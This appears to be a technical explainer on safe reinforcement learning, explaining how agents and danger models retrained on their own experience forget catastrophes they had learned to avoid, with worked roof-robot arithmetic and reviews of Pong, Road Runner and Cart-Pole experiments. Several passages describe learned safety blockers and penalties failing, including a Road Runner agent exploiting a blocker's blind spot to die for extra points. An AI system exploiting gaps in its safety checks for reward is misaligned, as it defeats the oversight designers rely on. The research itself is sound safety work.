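# How Continually Retrained Danger Models Forget the Catastrophes an Agent Has Learned to Avoid

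## Agents, danger models and the data they learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying actions. It receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. Learning this way is a problem when some errors are unacceptable, so designers often add a second learned model, called a danger model, which scores how dangerous a situation or action is and steers the agent away from harm. The agent's behavior, in turn, affects the data the danger model learns from. Once the agent avoids a danger, its new experience no longer contains that danger, and a danger model that keeps training on new experience can lose the ability to recognize it. This problem concerns both safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to limit harm while an agent learns and acts, and continual learning,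 which studies how neural networks can learn from new data without forgetting what they learned from old data.

### A robot near an edge

An example is a robot that clears moss from a flat roof with no railing. The moss grows thickest at the rim, so the robot gets more reward the closer it works to the edge. Its positions are numbered by their distance from the drop, with position 1 right beside it. A step that ends at position 5 gives a reward of 1, a step that ends at position 4 gives 2, and so on up to 5 at position 1. Only at position 1 does the robot risk slipping off, with a 1 percent chance on every step, and a fall ends the run.

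The position is the state. The actions are moving one position outward, moving one inward, or staying. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the agent's action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a robot that works at position 2 forever collects a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. At position 1 the expected total is 5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 45.9, because the robot has a 1 percent chance at each step of falling and earning nothing more. Maximizing reward alone therefore favors working at the rim, although a robot that does so has a 63 percent chance of falling within 100 steps.

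A real agent does not know the slip rate and has to estimate such sums from experience. The value function Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Q-learning, the method behind much of the work on forgotten catastrophes, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

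Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far one step moves the estimate. The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Suppose the robot moves from position 2 to position 1, earns 5, and currently estimates the value of the best action at position 1 as 30. The target is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. If the old estimate was 20 and η is 0.5, the new one is 26. If the robot slips instead, there is no next state and the target is just 5. Unless the designers add a penalty for falling, a fall affects Q only through low targets like this one.

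A table can hold Q for five positions but not for camera images, so a neural network has to replace the table. The network is trained to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. The best-known version is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which in 2015 learned to play Atari video games from the screen image.

### Where the training data come from

An agent's policy determines which states it visits, and so what it can learn from. On-policy data come from the current version of the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) points out that each update changes the network and with it the policy, so samples gathered before the update came from a different policy. Strictly speaking, data therefore stay on-policy for only one update. On-policy methods discard experience soon after using it.

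Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning it can learn from steps taken under older policies. Such methods usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which training batches are drawn at random. Murphy explains that this is useful because each step can be used in many updates and random draws break up the correlation between neighboring steps.

The buffer is finite, however. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) describes the typical design as a first-in, first-out queue of fixed capacity, in which new steps overwrite the oldest once it is full. Fujita's own DQN runs used a capacity of 1 million steps and batches of 32. At that capacity, according to *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), the oldest policy with data still in the buffer is 250,000 updates old. The agent therefore trains on a single fall from the roof about eight times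 on average before newer steps overwrite it. After that, its only record of the fall is whatever trace remains in its network's weights.

### Catastrophes, danger states and costs

A catastrophe is an outcome the designers want never to happen, whatever reward it brings. A danger state is a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) defines danger states exactly, as those within a chosen number of steps of the nearest catastrophe. It also assumes that the best policy rarely or never enters them. This assumption fails for the roof robot, because position 1 is both a danger state and the position with the highest reward. In such a case the designers have to add the ban on falling themselves, because the reward does not include it.

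*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) calls a state "irrecoverable" if it is not yet unsafe but leads to an unsafe one whatever the agent does. A robot at position 1 can still back away from the rim, but one already tipping over it is in an irrecoverable state. A danger model that flags only the tipping robot does so too late to prevent the fall.

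Many designers record harm in a separate signal, called the cost, instead of changing the reward. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes several kinds of cost. For example, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it leaves a permitted region or exceeds a speed limit, and a cost that grows as it rises above a set height. For the roof robot, a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0.

### What danger models compute, and what designers do with the score

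A danger model takes a state, or a state and a proposed action, and outputs a score. Researchers have built several kinds. A fear model estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. A constraint network marks some states or actions as forbidden. A blocker is a classifier that is trained on human decisions to stop actions and then stops such actions itself. A safety critic estimates the probability of a future failure and is trained in much the same way as a Q-function.

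*Learning to be Safe* (2020) explains that ordinary classification is not enough for a safety critic. A classifier can learn from labels which single moments are unsafe, but the critic has to estimate risk over all future steps. Its target is 1 when a step ends in failure and otherwise the discounted estimate for the next step. For a robot that stays at position 1, where each step carries a 0.01 chance of falling, a discount of 0.9 gives a value of 0.01/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.092. With no discount the value would be 1, because a robot that stays at the rim forever is certain to fall eventually. The paper also notes that the critic needs examples of unsafe states and actions from an earlier training phase.

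The score can be used as a penalty on reward. For a model that predicts falls within ten steps, the correct score is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, at position 1 and 0 at position 2 for a robot that stays there. Subtracting ten times the score from each reward lowers the value of working at the rim from 45.9 to about 37.1. This is less than the value of 40 at position 2, so the robot has a reason to stay back. But if the score at position 1 falls below 0.064, working at the rim has the higher value again. A danger model can therefore fail in this role even while its output still ranks the two positions correctly.

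An agent can also use the score directly to control which actions it takes. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) compares the score of each proposed action with a threshold and allows the action only if the score is lower. With a threshold of 0.08, the roof robot could never step from position 2 to position 1, however much moss grew there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) changes an unsafe action as little as possible instead of rejecting it. Its method works with critics that score states alone or states with actions.

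Other designers set a limit on expected cost. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. The task is to maximize J_r while keeping J_c at or below a limit d. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way of turning this into a problem without a separate constraint:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

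The multiplier λ sets how heavily expected cost counts against reward. Training raises λ while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The expected cost of working at the rim is still 0.092, so λ has to pass 64 before position 2 becomes the better choice. Here the danger model estimates J_c. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes agents with one critic for reward and another for cost, and says that in complex environments the cost estimate may come from a classifier that separates safe from unsafe actions.

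A limit on average cost gives weak protection against catastrophe, because with d = 0.05 the robot may still spend part of its time at the rim. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that such limits treat rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) mentions two stricter variants, one that caps the expected cost of each step and one that replaces the average with conditional value-at-risk, which is based on the worst share of outcomes.

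### Missed dangers and false alarms

A danger model makes a false negative when it scores a dangerous state or action as safe, and a false positive when it scores a safe one as dangerous. On the roof, a false positive at position 2 drives the robot back to position 3 and cuts its value from 40 to 30, while a false negative at position 1 puts it back on the rim. The false negative is worse here, so it makes sense to prefer false positives. The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* does this by deliberately overestimating the probability of failure.

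False positives are also harder to discover than false negatives. The robot discovers a false negative by falling, which provides a new example of danger but is the event the model was meant to prevent. It may never discover a false positive, because it avoids the place where it could learn that nothing happens.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network loses something it had learned because it trains on data that no longer contain it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed the damage would be mild, since the many small changes made to learn a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on an old one. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically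 forgot the first, even after little training on the second. The same network can learn both sets if training mixes them, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

The cause lies in shared weights. Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Replay in Deep Learning*, put it simply: learning has to change weights, and some of those weights also carry earlier learning. A small linear danger model shows the arithmetic. Let it describe each state s by a list of features φ(s) and compute the score f(s) as a weighted sum of them. After one training step on a state s′ with error e (the correct score minus the current one), the score of any other state s changes by

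$$\Delta f(s) = \eta\, e\; \phi(s') \cdot \phi(s)$$

The last product measures how much the two descriptions overlap. Suppose each position has overlap 1 with itself, positions 1 and 2 have overlap 0.6, and the model starts from zero and learns from falls to score position 1 at 0.096. Position 2 then scores 0.058, although the model has trained on no examples of it. If the model next trains only on position 2, with the correct label of 0, until it fits that label, the score at position 1 drops to 0.061, although none of the new examples were of position 1. A blocker with its threshold at 0.08 would now let the robot step out to the rim.

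A lookup table with one entry per state is the special case with no overlap between states. Training on position 2 changes only the entry for position 2, so the entry for the rim keeps its value for as long as the robot stays away from the rim. Lipton and colleagues could therefore write that an agent with a table never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes. This holds only for entries the agent leaves alone. If the task changes and the agent retrains the same entries, new values replace the old ones. Graham (2026) studied this kind of forgetting in tables in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

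Tables, however, do not work for camera images or continuous positions, because the agent hardly ever encounters the same state twice. The overlap that causes forgetting also lets a network make estimates for states it has never encountered. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as a dilemma, because coupling between states can spoil old estimates through interference but also speeds up learning where the states really are alike.

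Recent work on language models suggests that forgetting is less uniform than the early results implied. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a model on a tool-use task under different settings. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its old abilities. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on invented biographies and then only on new ones. Recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered although those facts never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. The network had temporarily lost access to some of the facts, and only the slow decline was erasure. Neither experiment involved a danger model, where even a temporary loss may be harmful because a robot could fall during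 the many updates before the warning returns.

### Frozen and retrained danger models

A danger model can forget only if its weights still change. A frozen model stops learning before the agent starts to rely on it, so it can't forget, but it also can't learn about new dangers or correct its mistakes. If the designers move the robot to a roof with a skylight, the model has no examples of skylights. Any false negative it had on the first day is still there a year later.

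A retrained model keeps learning alongside the agent. It can learn about the skylight, and it can correct false alarms at position 2 if the robot ever goes there, but it can also forget that the rim is dangerous. Which of these happens depends on the data in each new batch. Designers can mix old examples with new ones, as a fear model with a permanent store of danger states does. They can also retrain the whole network from scratch on everything collected so far, which van de Ven and colleagues report is common practice in industry despite the computation it requires. If designers use only the robot's latest experience, and the robot has learned to avoid the rim, the batches contain many examples of moss and none of falls.

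## How avoidance removes danger from the training data

Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, an early version of the 2018 paper, traced how an agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes can return to them: training on the data that its safe policy gathers can yield a policy that is no longer safe. On the roof, the full loop runs like this:

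1. The robot works at the rim, where the moss is thickest, and falls several times.
2. The value function and the danger model train on the falls. The estimated value of the rim drops and its danger score rises.
3. The policy keeps the robot at position 2, and the falls stop.
4. New experience comes only from positions 2 to 5. Falls become a smaller and smaller share of the data, and in a buffer of fixed size new steps eventually overwrite the last one.
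5. Each update on positions 2 to 5 also shifts the networks' outputs at position 1, because the positions share weights. No example from position 1 corrects the shift.
6. The shifts add up until a step outward has a higher estimated value than staying put, and the robot returns to the rim.
7. The robot falls again, the networks learn again, and the loop starts over.

Shifts in output at states outside the training batch are a normal part of training. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, call them churn. For a value network trained on one pair (s, a) with error δ, the churn at another pair (s̄, ā) is approximately

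$$\Delta Q(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \eta\,\delta(s,a)\;\nabla Q(\bar s,\bar a)\cdot\nabla Q(s,a)$$

This is the same formula as for the linear danger model, with the network's gradients in place of the feature lists. Tang and Berseth cite a 2022 measurement by Schaul and colleagues, who found that a single ordinary update to a variant of DQN changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of the states in the replay buffer. Tang and Berseth also show that the errors compound, because churn in the value estimates misdirects the next policy update and churn in the policy changes the values the agent has to estimate. Later updates can repair the damage in states the agent still visits, but the robot no longer visits the rim, so the damage remains there.

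Networks forget to some degree even when their data never change. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests a learner by training it on its own predictions, which contain no new information, and measuring how much its later predictions change. The paper proves that the average change is zero for an exact Bayesian learner. The predictions of networks trained by gradient descent changed in every setting tested, including those with a fixed data distribution. Forgetting therefore starts without avoidance, but avoidance removes the examples that would otherwise keep reversing it.

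### How fast the examples run out

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much rarer attempts at a catastrophic action became as an agent learned to avoid it. For the test, the researchers declared a zone near the bottom of the screen in the video game Pong catastrophic, and a human blocked every move into it while the agent learned to play. Over about four hours, 1 in 166 observations was an attempt to enter the zone. After 200,000 frames, once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the rate was around 1 in 100,000.

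Simple arithmetic gives the effect of such a decline on a replay buffer. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not measurements. Let a catastrophe happen with probability p at each step, independently of other steps, and let the buffer hold the last N steps. On average it then contains pN catastrophes, and the chance that it contains none is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Let N be 1 million, which *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) describes as the default for tasks as different as Atari games and a physical robot arm. Each batch has 32 steps.

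| Catastrophe rate per step | Expected number in the buffer | Chance of none | Average updates from one catastrophe sample to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 166 | about 6,000 | practically 0 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 3,125 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 37% | 31,250 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 312,500 |

When catastrophes occur once in 100,000 steps, the buffer almost certainly contains some, but the network trains on one only about once every 3,125 updates, with roughly 100,000 other steps in between. At 1 in 10 million, the buffer usually contains none. Labeling the ten steps before each fall as dangerous gives the danger model ten times as many examples, but they leave the buffer together with the fall.

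These figures are too favorable because they are calculated as if catastrophes were independent, when an agent that relapses tends to have several in a row. If catastrophes come in bursts of ten, then at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a buffer contains one burst on average, and the chance that it contains no catastrophes rises from 0.005 percent to 37 percent.

Prioritized buffers favor steps on which the network's error is large, but they can't replay a step that newer ones have overwritten. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) describes an agent that crosses an obstacle course with penalized spikes, always starting from the same corner. The paper suggests that both ordinary and prioritized buffers may have led the value function to overfit to routes that avoid the spikes. It adds that the forgetting may do little harm in this task, because nobody expects the agent to cope with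 being pushed off its route. A robot on a windy roof would need to cope with that.

A larger buffer keeps each fall for longer, but the agent is also likely to take longer to train on it for the first time. Zhang and Sutton consider an agent that draws one stored step at random at every time step from a full buffer of size m. The chance that it has trained on a new event within k steps is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k. Within 1,000 steps of a fall, this chance is about 10 percent with a buffer of 10,000 and 0.1 percent with a buffer of 1 million. In their runs on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, neural-network agents with a buffer of 1,000 steps did best, and those with 100,000 or 1 million failed to solve the task.

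### Keeping the whole history

Designers could also keep all of the agent's experience and sample training batches from it uniformly. Lipton and colleagues argue that the avoided states still shrink to a vanishing part of the training data, because safe steps keep arriving. Suppose the robot falls 500 times early on and then never again. After 1 million steps, falls are 0.05 percent of the data, and the network trains on one about every 63 updates. After 100 million steps, they are 0.0005 percent, and the network trains on one about every 6,250 updates.

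The share declines more slowly than in a first-in, first-out buffer, where it drops to zero once the last fall is N steps old. With one update every four steps, each stored fall comes up in training about 8 ln(t₂/t₁) times between step t₁ and step t₂, which is about 18 times between 1 million and 10 million steps and another 18 between 10 million and 100 million. Each stored fall continues to be sampled, but every 18 repetitions have to offset ten times as many updates as the previous 18.

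### A long-run rate of catastrophes

The loop implies that the catastrophe rate levels off above zero. Suppose a lesson lasts M steps without a reminder, and each relapse costs k catastrophes before the agent has relearned it. If the relapse is short compared with M, then

$$\text{long-run rate} \approx \frac{k}{M}$$

With M at 1 million steps and k at 10, the rate is one catastrophe per 100,000 steps, or 1,000 in 100 million steps, so the agent's catastrophes are rare but never stop.

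The model assumes that the agent keeps training, that M and k have stable averages, that nothing reminds the agent of the danger between relapses, and that the agent learns the lesson equally well from each relapse. The last assumption matters most. If each lesson lasted twice as long as the one before, the same 100 million steps would contain about six relapses instead of a hundred, and the rate would keep falling toward zero. It is therefore worth checking the training log to see whether the intervals between relapses grow.

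Lipton and colleagues, using a pole-balancing task, and Saunders and colleagues, using Pong, both found that catastrophe rates settled above zero. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) mentions an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The paper links these crashes to forgetting as crashes become rare, but only as a conjecture.

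The model also gives a lower limit on the accident rate of any agent whose only reminders are real accidents. Such an agent needs at least one accident every M steps to retain what it has learned, so its accident rate can't fall below 1/M, however quickly it relearns. A lower rate requires reminders that are not accidents, or a larger M.

### Three places where the lesson can be lost

In Q-learning, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so an error in the value function directly affects its behavior. The estimate for the rim gradually rises above the estimate for position 2, and the robot steps outward.

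Other agents have a separate policy network. The network's output at position 2 can shift toward the outward step even while the value estimate for the rim is still correctly low. The Pong agent was of this type, and Saunders and colleagues looked for forgetting in its policy network.

The danger model can also forget that the rim is dangerous, and its score for the rim then drops below the level that triggers a penalty or a block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* gives this risk of forgetting as a reason for storing unsafe examples separately. As the policy improves, a safety predictor's data shift toward safe samples, and the predictor may forget failures it once recognized. This is a rationale for a design, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of forgetting.

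The robot usually falls only if more than one of these failures occurs. If only the value function forgets, a blocker can still stop the robot at position 2, or a fear penalty can lower the value of position 1 again before the robot slips. If only the danger model forgets, the policy still keeps the robot back. But the failures are not independent, because the same gap in the data affects all the networks. Lipton and colleagues therefore say that a fear model can prevent new catastrophes only if it doesn't itself forget.

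To find out which network has forgotten without letting the robot fall, designers can save a fixed set of danger states, keep it out of training, and run each saved version of the networks on it. A rising value at the rim points to the value network, a rising probability of stepping outward points to the policy network, and a falling danger score points to the danger model.

### Why a larger penalty does not solve the problem

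An obvious response is to penalize falls so heavily that no amount of moss could justify one. With a penalty of 1,000 per fall, the value of working at the rim is (5 − 0.01 × 1,000)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about −46, compared with 40 at position 2. As with the multiplier, any value above 64 is enough to make position 2 the better choice.

However, the penalty affects training only through stored falls. Only 1 in 100 steps at the rim ends in a fall, so if the buffer still holds 50 rim steps, the chance that none of them is a fall is 60 percent. The network then fits the value the rim would have if nobody ever slipped, which is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If no rim steps remain, the estimate shifts as the network learns about neighboring positions. The size of the penalty does not appear in the training targets in either case.

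A larger penalty delays relapse somewhat, because the estimate starts lower. Suppose that once the falls are gone from the training data, each update closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the estimate and 50, and the robot relapses when the estimate passes 40. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 then doubles the time to relapse, and raising it to 100,000 triples it. Making the penalty 100 times larger therefore cuts the long-run rate of falls to a third at best. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty higher than the maximum reward from an episode, and the agent still kept causing catastrophes.

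The same thing happens in constrained training, where a multiplier replaces the fixed penalty. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe one has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. The policy trains on the predictions of a learned model, which predicts a cost of 0 for both actions because its data happened to contain no example of the cost. The policy therefore chooses the unsafe action. Each real violation raises the multiplier, but the multiplier times a predicted cost of 0 is still 0, so the multiplier grows without limit while the policy stays the same. This model never learned the cost, but one that had learned and forgotten it would give the same result. The example assumes that the new violations never reach the cost model's training data.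 If they do, the model can learn from them, and the policy enters the loop instead of violating the limit permanently.

### Other causes of recurring catastrophes

Catastrophes can recur even when the danger model has forgotten nothing. If the penalty for a fall is below 64, for example, the roof robot goes to the rim because that is the most rewarding place to work. Several other causes can produce a similar record.

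Random exploration can also cause falls. Many agents occasionally take a random action to keep learning about alternatives. If the robot at position 2 does this on 1 percent of steps and picks one of three actions at random, it goes to the rim once in 300 steps. It slips on 1 percent of those visits, so it falls about once in 30,000 steps. This is more often than the 1 in 100,000 in the long-run example, even with no forgetting. Unlike falls from forgetting, which come in bursts and continue without random actions, these falls are spread evenly over time and stop when the designers switch off the randomness.

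Saunders and colleagues tested this in Pong by switching off random exploration and learning separately. Attempted catastrophes became rarer only when they stopped the learning, which rules out random exploration as the main cause. But freezing the weights also stops ordinary churn and every other instability of training, so the result doesn't show that missing data were the cause. A more direct test is to put old danger examples back into the agent's batches while it keeps learning. Lipton and colleagues tried a version of this on their simple tasks by sampling catastrophic states more often, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent also needs the wider zone of danger around a catastrophe. Their result is evidence against the simplest account, in which replaying a few catastrophes would be enough.

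Constrained training can also oscillate because the multiplier lags behind changes in the policy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this lag makes the penalty too weak for a while and then too strong. On the roof, with a cost limit of 0.05, the robot retreats once the multiplier rises past 64. Its cost is then below the limit, so the multiplier falls until going to the rim is worth the penalty again. The cost estimate can be correct throughout. To recognize this cause, designers can check whether the multiplier dropped before each violation while the danger scores on saved states stayed high. If so, holding the multiplier at a high value should end the violations. This explanation cannot apply when the cost limit is zero, because costs are never negative and a single multiplier updated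 from measured cost can then only rise or stay level.

Forgetting and oscillation can also occur in the same system. Zhang and colleagues study networks that output a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. They say that when the policy changes, the training data shifts and the network erases penalties for states that are still hazardous. Such a network works as a danger model, so the test on saved danger states applies to it too.

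The agent may also find a false negative that the danger model had from the start. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an optimizer searches many candidate actions for those with the best predicted outcomes, so it is likely to pick actions whose danger the model underestimates. This can happen even when the danger model is frozen. In the game Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker once and then left it unchanged. It worked well for most of the agent's training, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where it could die for extra points without being stopped.

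A danger model may have such gaps simply because it never had the relevant data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic that trains only on the actions of a cautious policy, for example one that never grasps a bag. At deployment, the critic has to evaluate actions that are almost absent from its training data, such as dragging the bag along a table.

Comparing the current danger model with a saved early copy separates these cases from forgetting. If the early copy gives the new catastrophe a high score and the current model gives it a low one, the model has forgotten it. If both scores are low, the model never learned to recognize it. The reward record also helps, because an agent that exploits a gap earns more reward as its catastrophes increase. In Road Runner, the death rate also spiked a few times before the agent found the corner, but reward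 fell during those spikes, so Saunders and colleagues did not count them as exploits.

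## Experiments in which avoided catastrophes came back

Most of the direct evidence for the loop comes from two teams. Both let agents learn from their catastrophes until the agents mostly avoided them, then kept training, and the catastrophes continued or came back.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show the problem in its simplest form. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, and its position s is a number between 0 and 1. Each episode starts somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The player can move left (a = −1) or right (a = +1), and its position changes by

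$$s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.01\,a_t + \text{Gaussian noise}$$

The reward at each step equals the player's height, s. If the position drops below 0 or rises above 1, the player falls and the episode ends. As on the roof, the reward is highest right beside a drop.

A good policy needs only one number, a threshold below which the player moves right and above which it moves left. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The player then stays near 0.9, earns about 0.9 points per step and falls less than once in a million steps. A player that always moves right from the middle of the hill falls after about 50 steps. Both players have collected about 38 points by then, but only the one using the threshold continues to earn points.

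A deep Q-network learns a good policy for this game and avoids the edge, but with further training it collapses to a policy that moves right in every position. This may happen because reward rises with height everywhere the player still goes, and a network with few recent falls in its data can extend that trend past the edge. Lipton and colleagues compare the game to a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave but causes injury if it goes just past the closest safe one. Under the collapsed policy, the player falls after roughly 25 to 75 steps, depending on where it starts, so new falls soon enter the buffer and the agent can learn to avoid the edge again.

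The other test was Cart-Pole, a standard task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A catastrophe is a fallen pole or a cart that runs off the track. A perfect policy would cause neither, but the deep Q-network's catastrophe rate settled at a constant above zero.

Adventure Seeker is better evidence of relapse than Cart-Pole. The policy itself went from good to bad in Adventure Seeker, which occasional random actions can't explain. The constant rate of catastrophes in Cart-Pole could also come from random actions, or from a policy that never became good enough.

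### Agents that only received penalties

Saunders and colleagues tested a scheme in which a human, and later a classifier, blocked an agent's catastrophic actions. They compared it with penalized agents, which a human also blocked at first. After that, nothing blocked the penalized agents, but they received a negative reward for every catastrophic action. The catastrophes were entering the forbidden zone in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

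Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalized agents caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

The penalty exceeded the agents' best return by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 points in Road Runner, so no return they achieved could have offset a catastrophe. The Road Runner agent also got stuck at random times in a policy that made it die quickly, which resembles the bursts that the loop should produce.

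The Space Invaders result is much weaker evidence of forgetting. That agent trained on rewards clipped to +1 or −1, so the penalty for hitting a barrier was no larger than the reward for one ordinary success, and accepting some damage to the barriers may have increased its total reward. It also acted at random on 1 percent of steps until the end of training. Its replay buffer held 1 million steps in a run of 2.5 million, so each catastrophe stayed in the buffer for up to 40 percent of the run.

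### The Pong test

To find out why the catastrophes persisted, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent tried to enter the forbidden zone. They studied the agent from their blocking scheme, not the one that only received penalties. The blocker stopped each attempt, and the agent received a penalty.

The agent used A3C, a method in which a policy network gives each action a probability and the agent samples its next action from those probabilities. A3C has no replay buffer, and this agent updated its policy every 20 steps and then discarded the data. At one attempt per 100,000 frames, only about one update in 5,000 would include an attempt.

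The experiments separately varied the learning rate, which was either left at 0.0001 or set to zero, and how the agent chose its actions, either drawing them at random or always taking the most probable one.

| Policy | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | On | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Most probable action | On | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Random draw | Off | 0.003 | 0.001 |
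| Most probable action | Off | 0 | 0 |

With learning on, removing the randomness increased the frequency of attempts from one every 83 episodes to one every 13. This is probably because an agent that always takes its top choice will attempt the catastrophe whenever that action ranks first, while an agent that draws at random will often pick something else.

Attempts became rarer under both policies when learning was turned off. The drop from 0.012 to 0.003 is only a little over two standard errors, so chance could account for part of it. The drop from 0.079 to zero is more than four standard errors and provides most of the evidence. Even that result depends partly on when the researchers froze the network, because the policy changes during learning and a version frozen at a bad moment would keep attempting the catastrophe.

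Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the ordinary learning agent would take the catastrophic action at a given opportunity. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

### Is it forgetting?

Saunders and colleagues write in one place that these results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting, and in another say they have shown it. The weaker wording is right, because freezing the weights stops every effect of training, not just forgetting.

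Sanati and colleagues define forgetting as the loss of information a learner once had, and distinguish it from a drop in performance and from a justified change of belief. A rise in catastrophes is a drop in performance, so calling it forgetting requires evidence that the agent lost what it knew about the danger.

Churn is the most serious rival explanation. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, also measured churn late in training. On Pong, when the agent was playing about as well as possible, each update still changed its preferred action in about 5 percent of states. To test whether shifting data caused this, they continued training a well-trained agent on data from a fixed policy, so that the data no longer changed as the agent did. The churn stayed high. An agent's preferred actions can therefore keep changing even when no danger disappears from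 its data.

The churn findings don't transfer directly to the Pong test, because Schaul and colleagues studied agents that choose actions by estimated value, whereas A3C has a separate policy network. Their results also give reason to doubt that churn alone would bring back a heavily penalized action, since churn fell when they used a training method that widens the gap in estimated value between the best action and the others. They suggest that churn mostly moves the agent among actions that look nearly equally good, which could even be an advantage when some actions are deadly. A catastrophic action with a probability of one in a billion is not close to being the agent's top choice. The two explanations may work together, with forgetting narrowing the gap until ordinary churn is enough to make the agent choose the catastrophic action.

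The Pong agent's training also included a small bonus for unpredictable behavior, which raises the probability of neglected actions. The bonus's direct effect on a rare action is roughly proportional to the action's current probability, so it is close to zero when that probability is one in a billion. The bonus is therefore unlikely to have started the rise in that probability, though it may have added to it later.

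Updates can also damage a policy by being too large. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes runs of PPO, a widely used successor to methods like A3C, on simulated robots. With longer training, performance gradually fell in several tasks but not in others. Where it fell, the policy also changed more and more with each update. Limiting the size of the network's weights kept these changes small and let performance keep improving. The Pong test can't rule out this kind of decline either.

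A better test would make the network remember more while it continues to learn. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) tried something close to this in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, replacing each weight with a chain of linked variables. The first variable serves as the weight and changes quickly. The later ones change progressively more slowly and pull it back toward its older values. The agent depended less on a replay buffer when learning a single task, which supports the idea that agents forget within one task as well as when the task changes.

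The pull toward older values also slows learning, so some of the benefit could come from smaller effective steps. To check for this, Kaplanis and colleagues compared against the ordinary agent at several learning rates in their experiments with two alternating tasks. They did not study catastrophes that an agent had learned to avoid.

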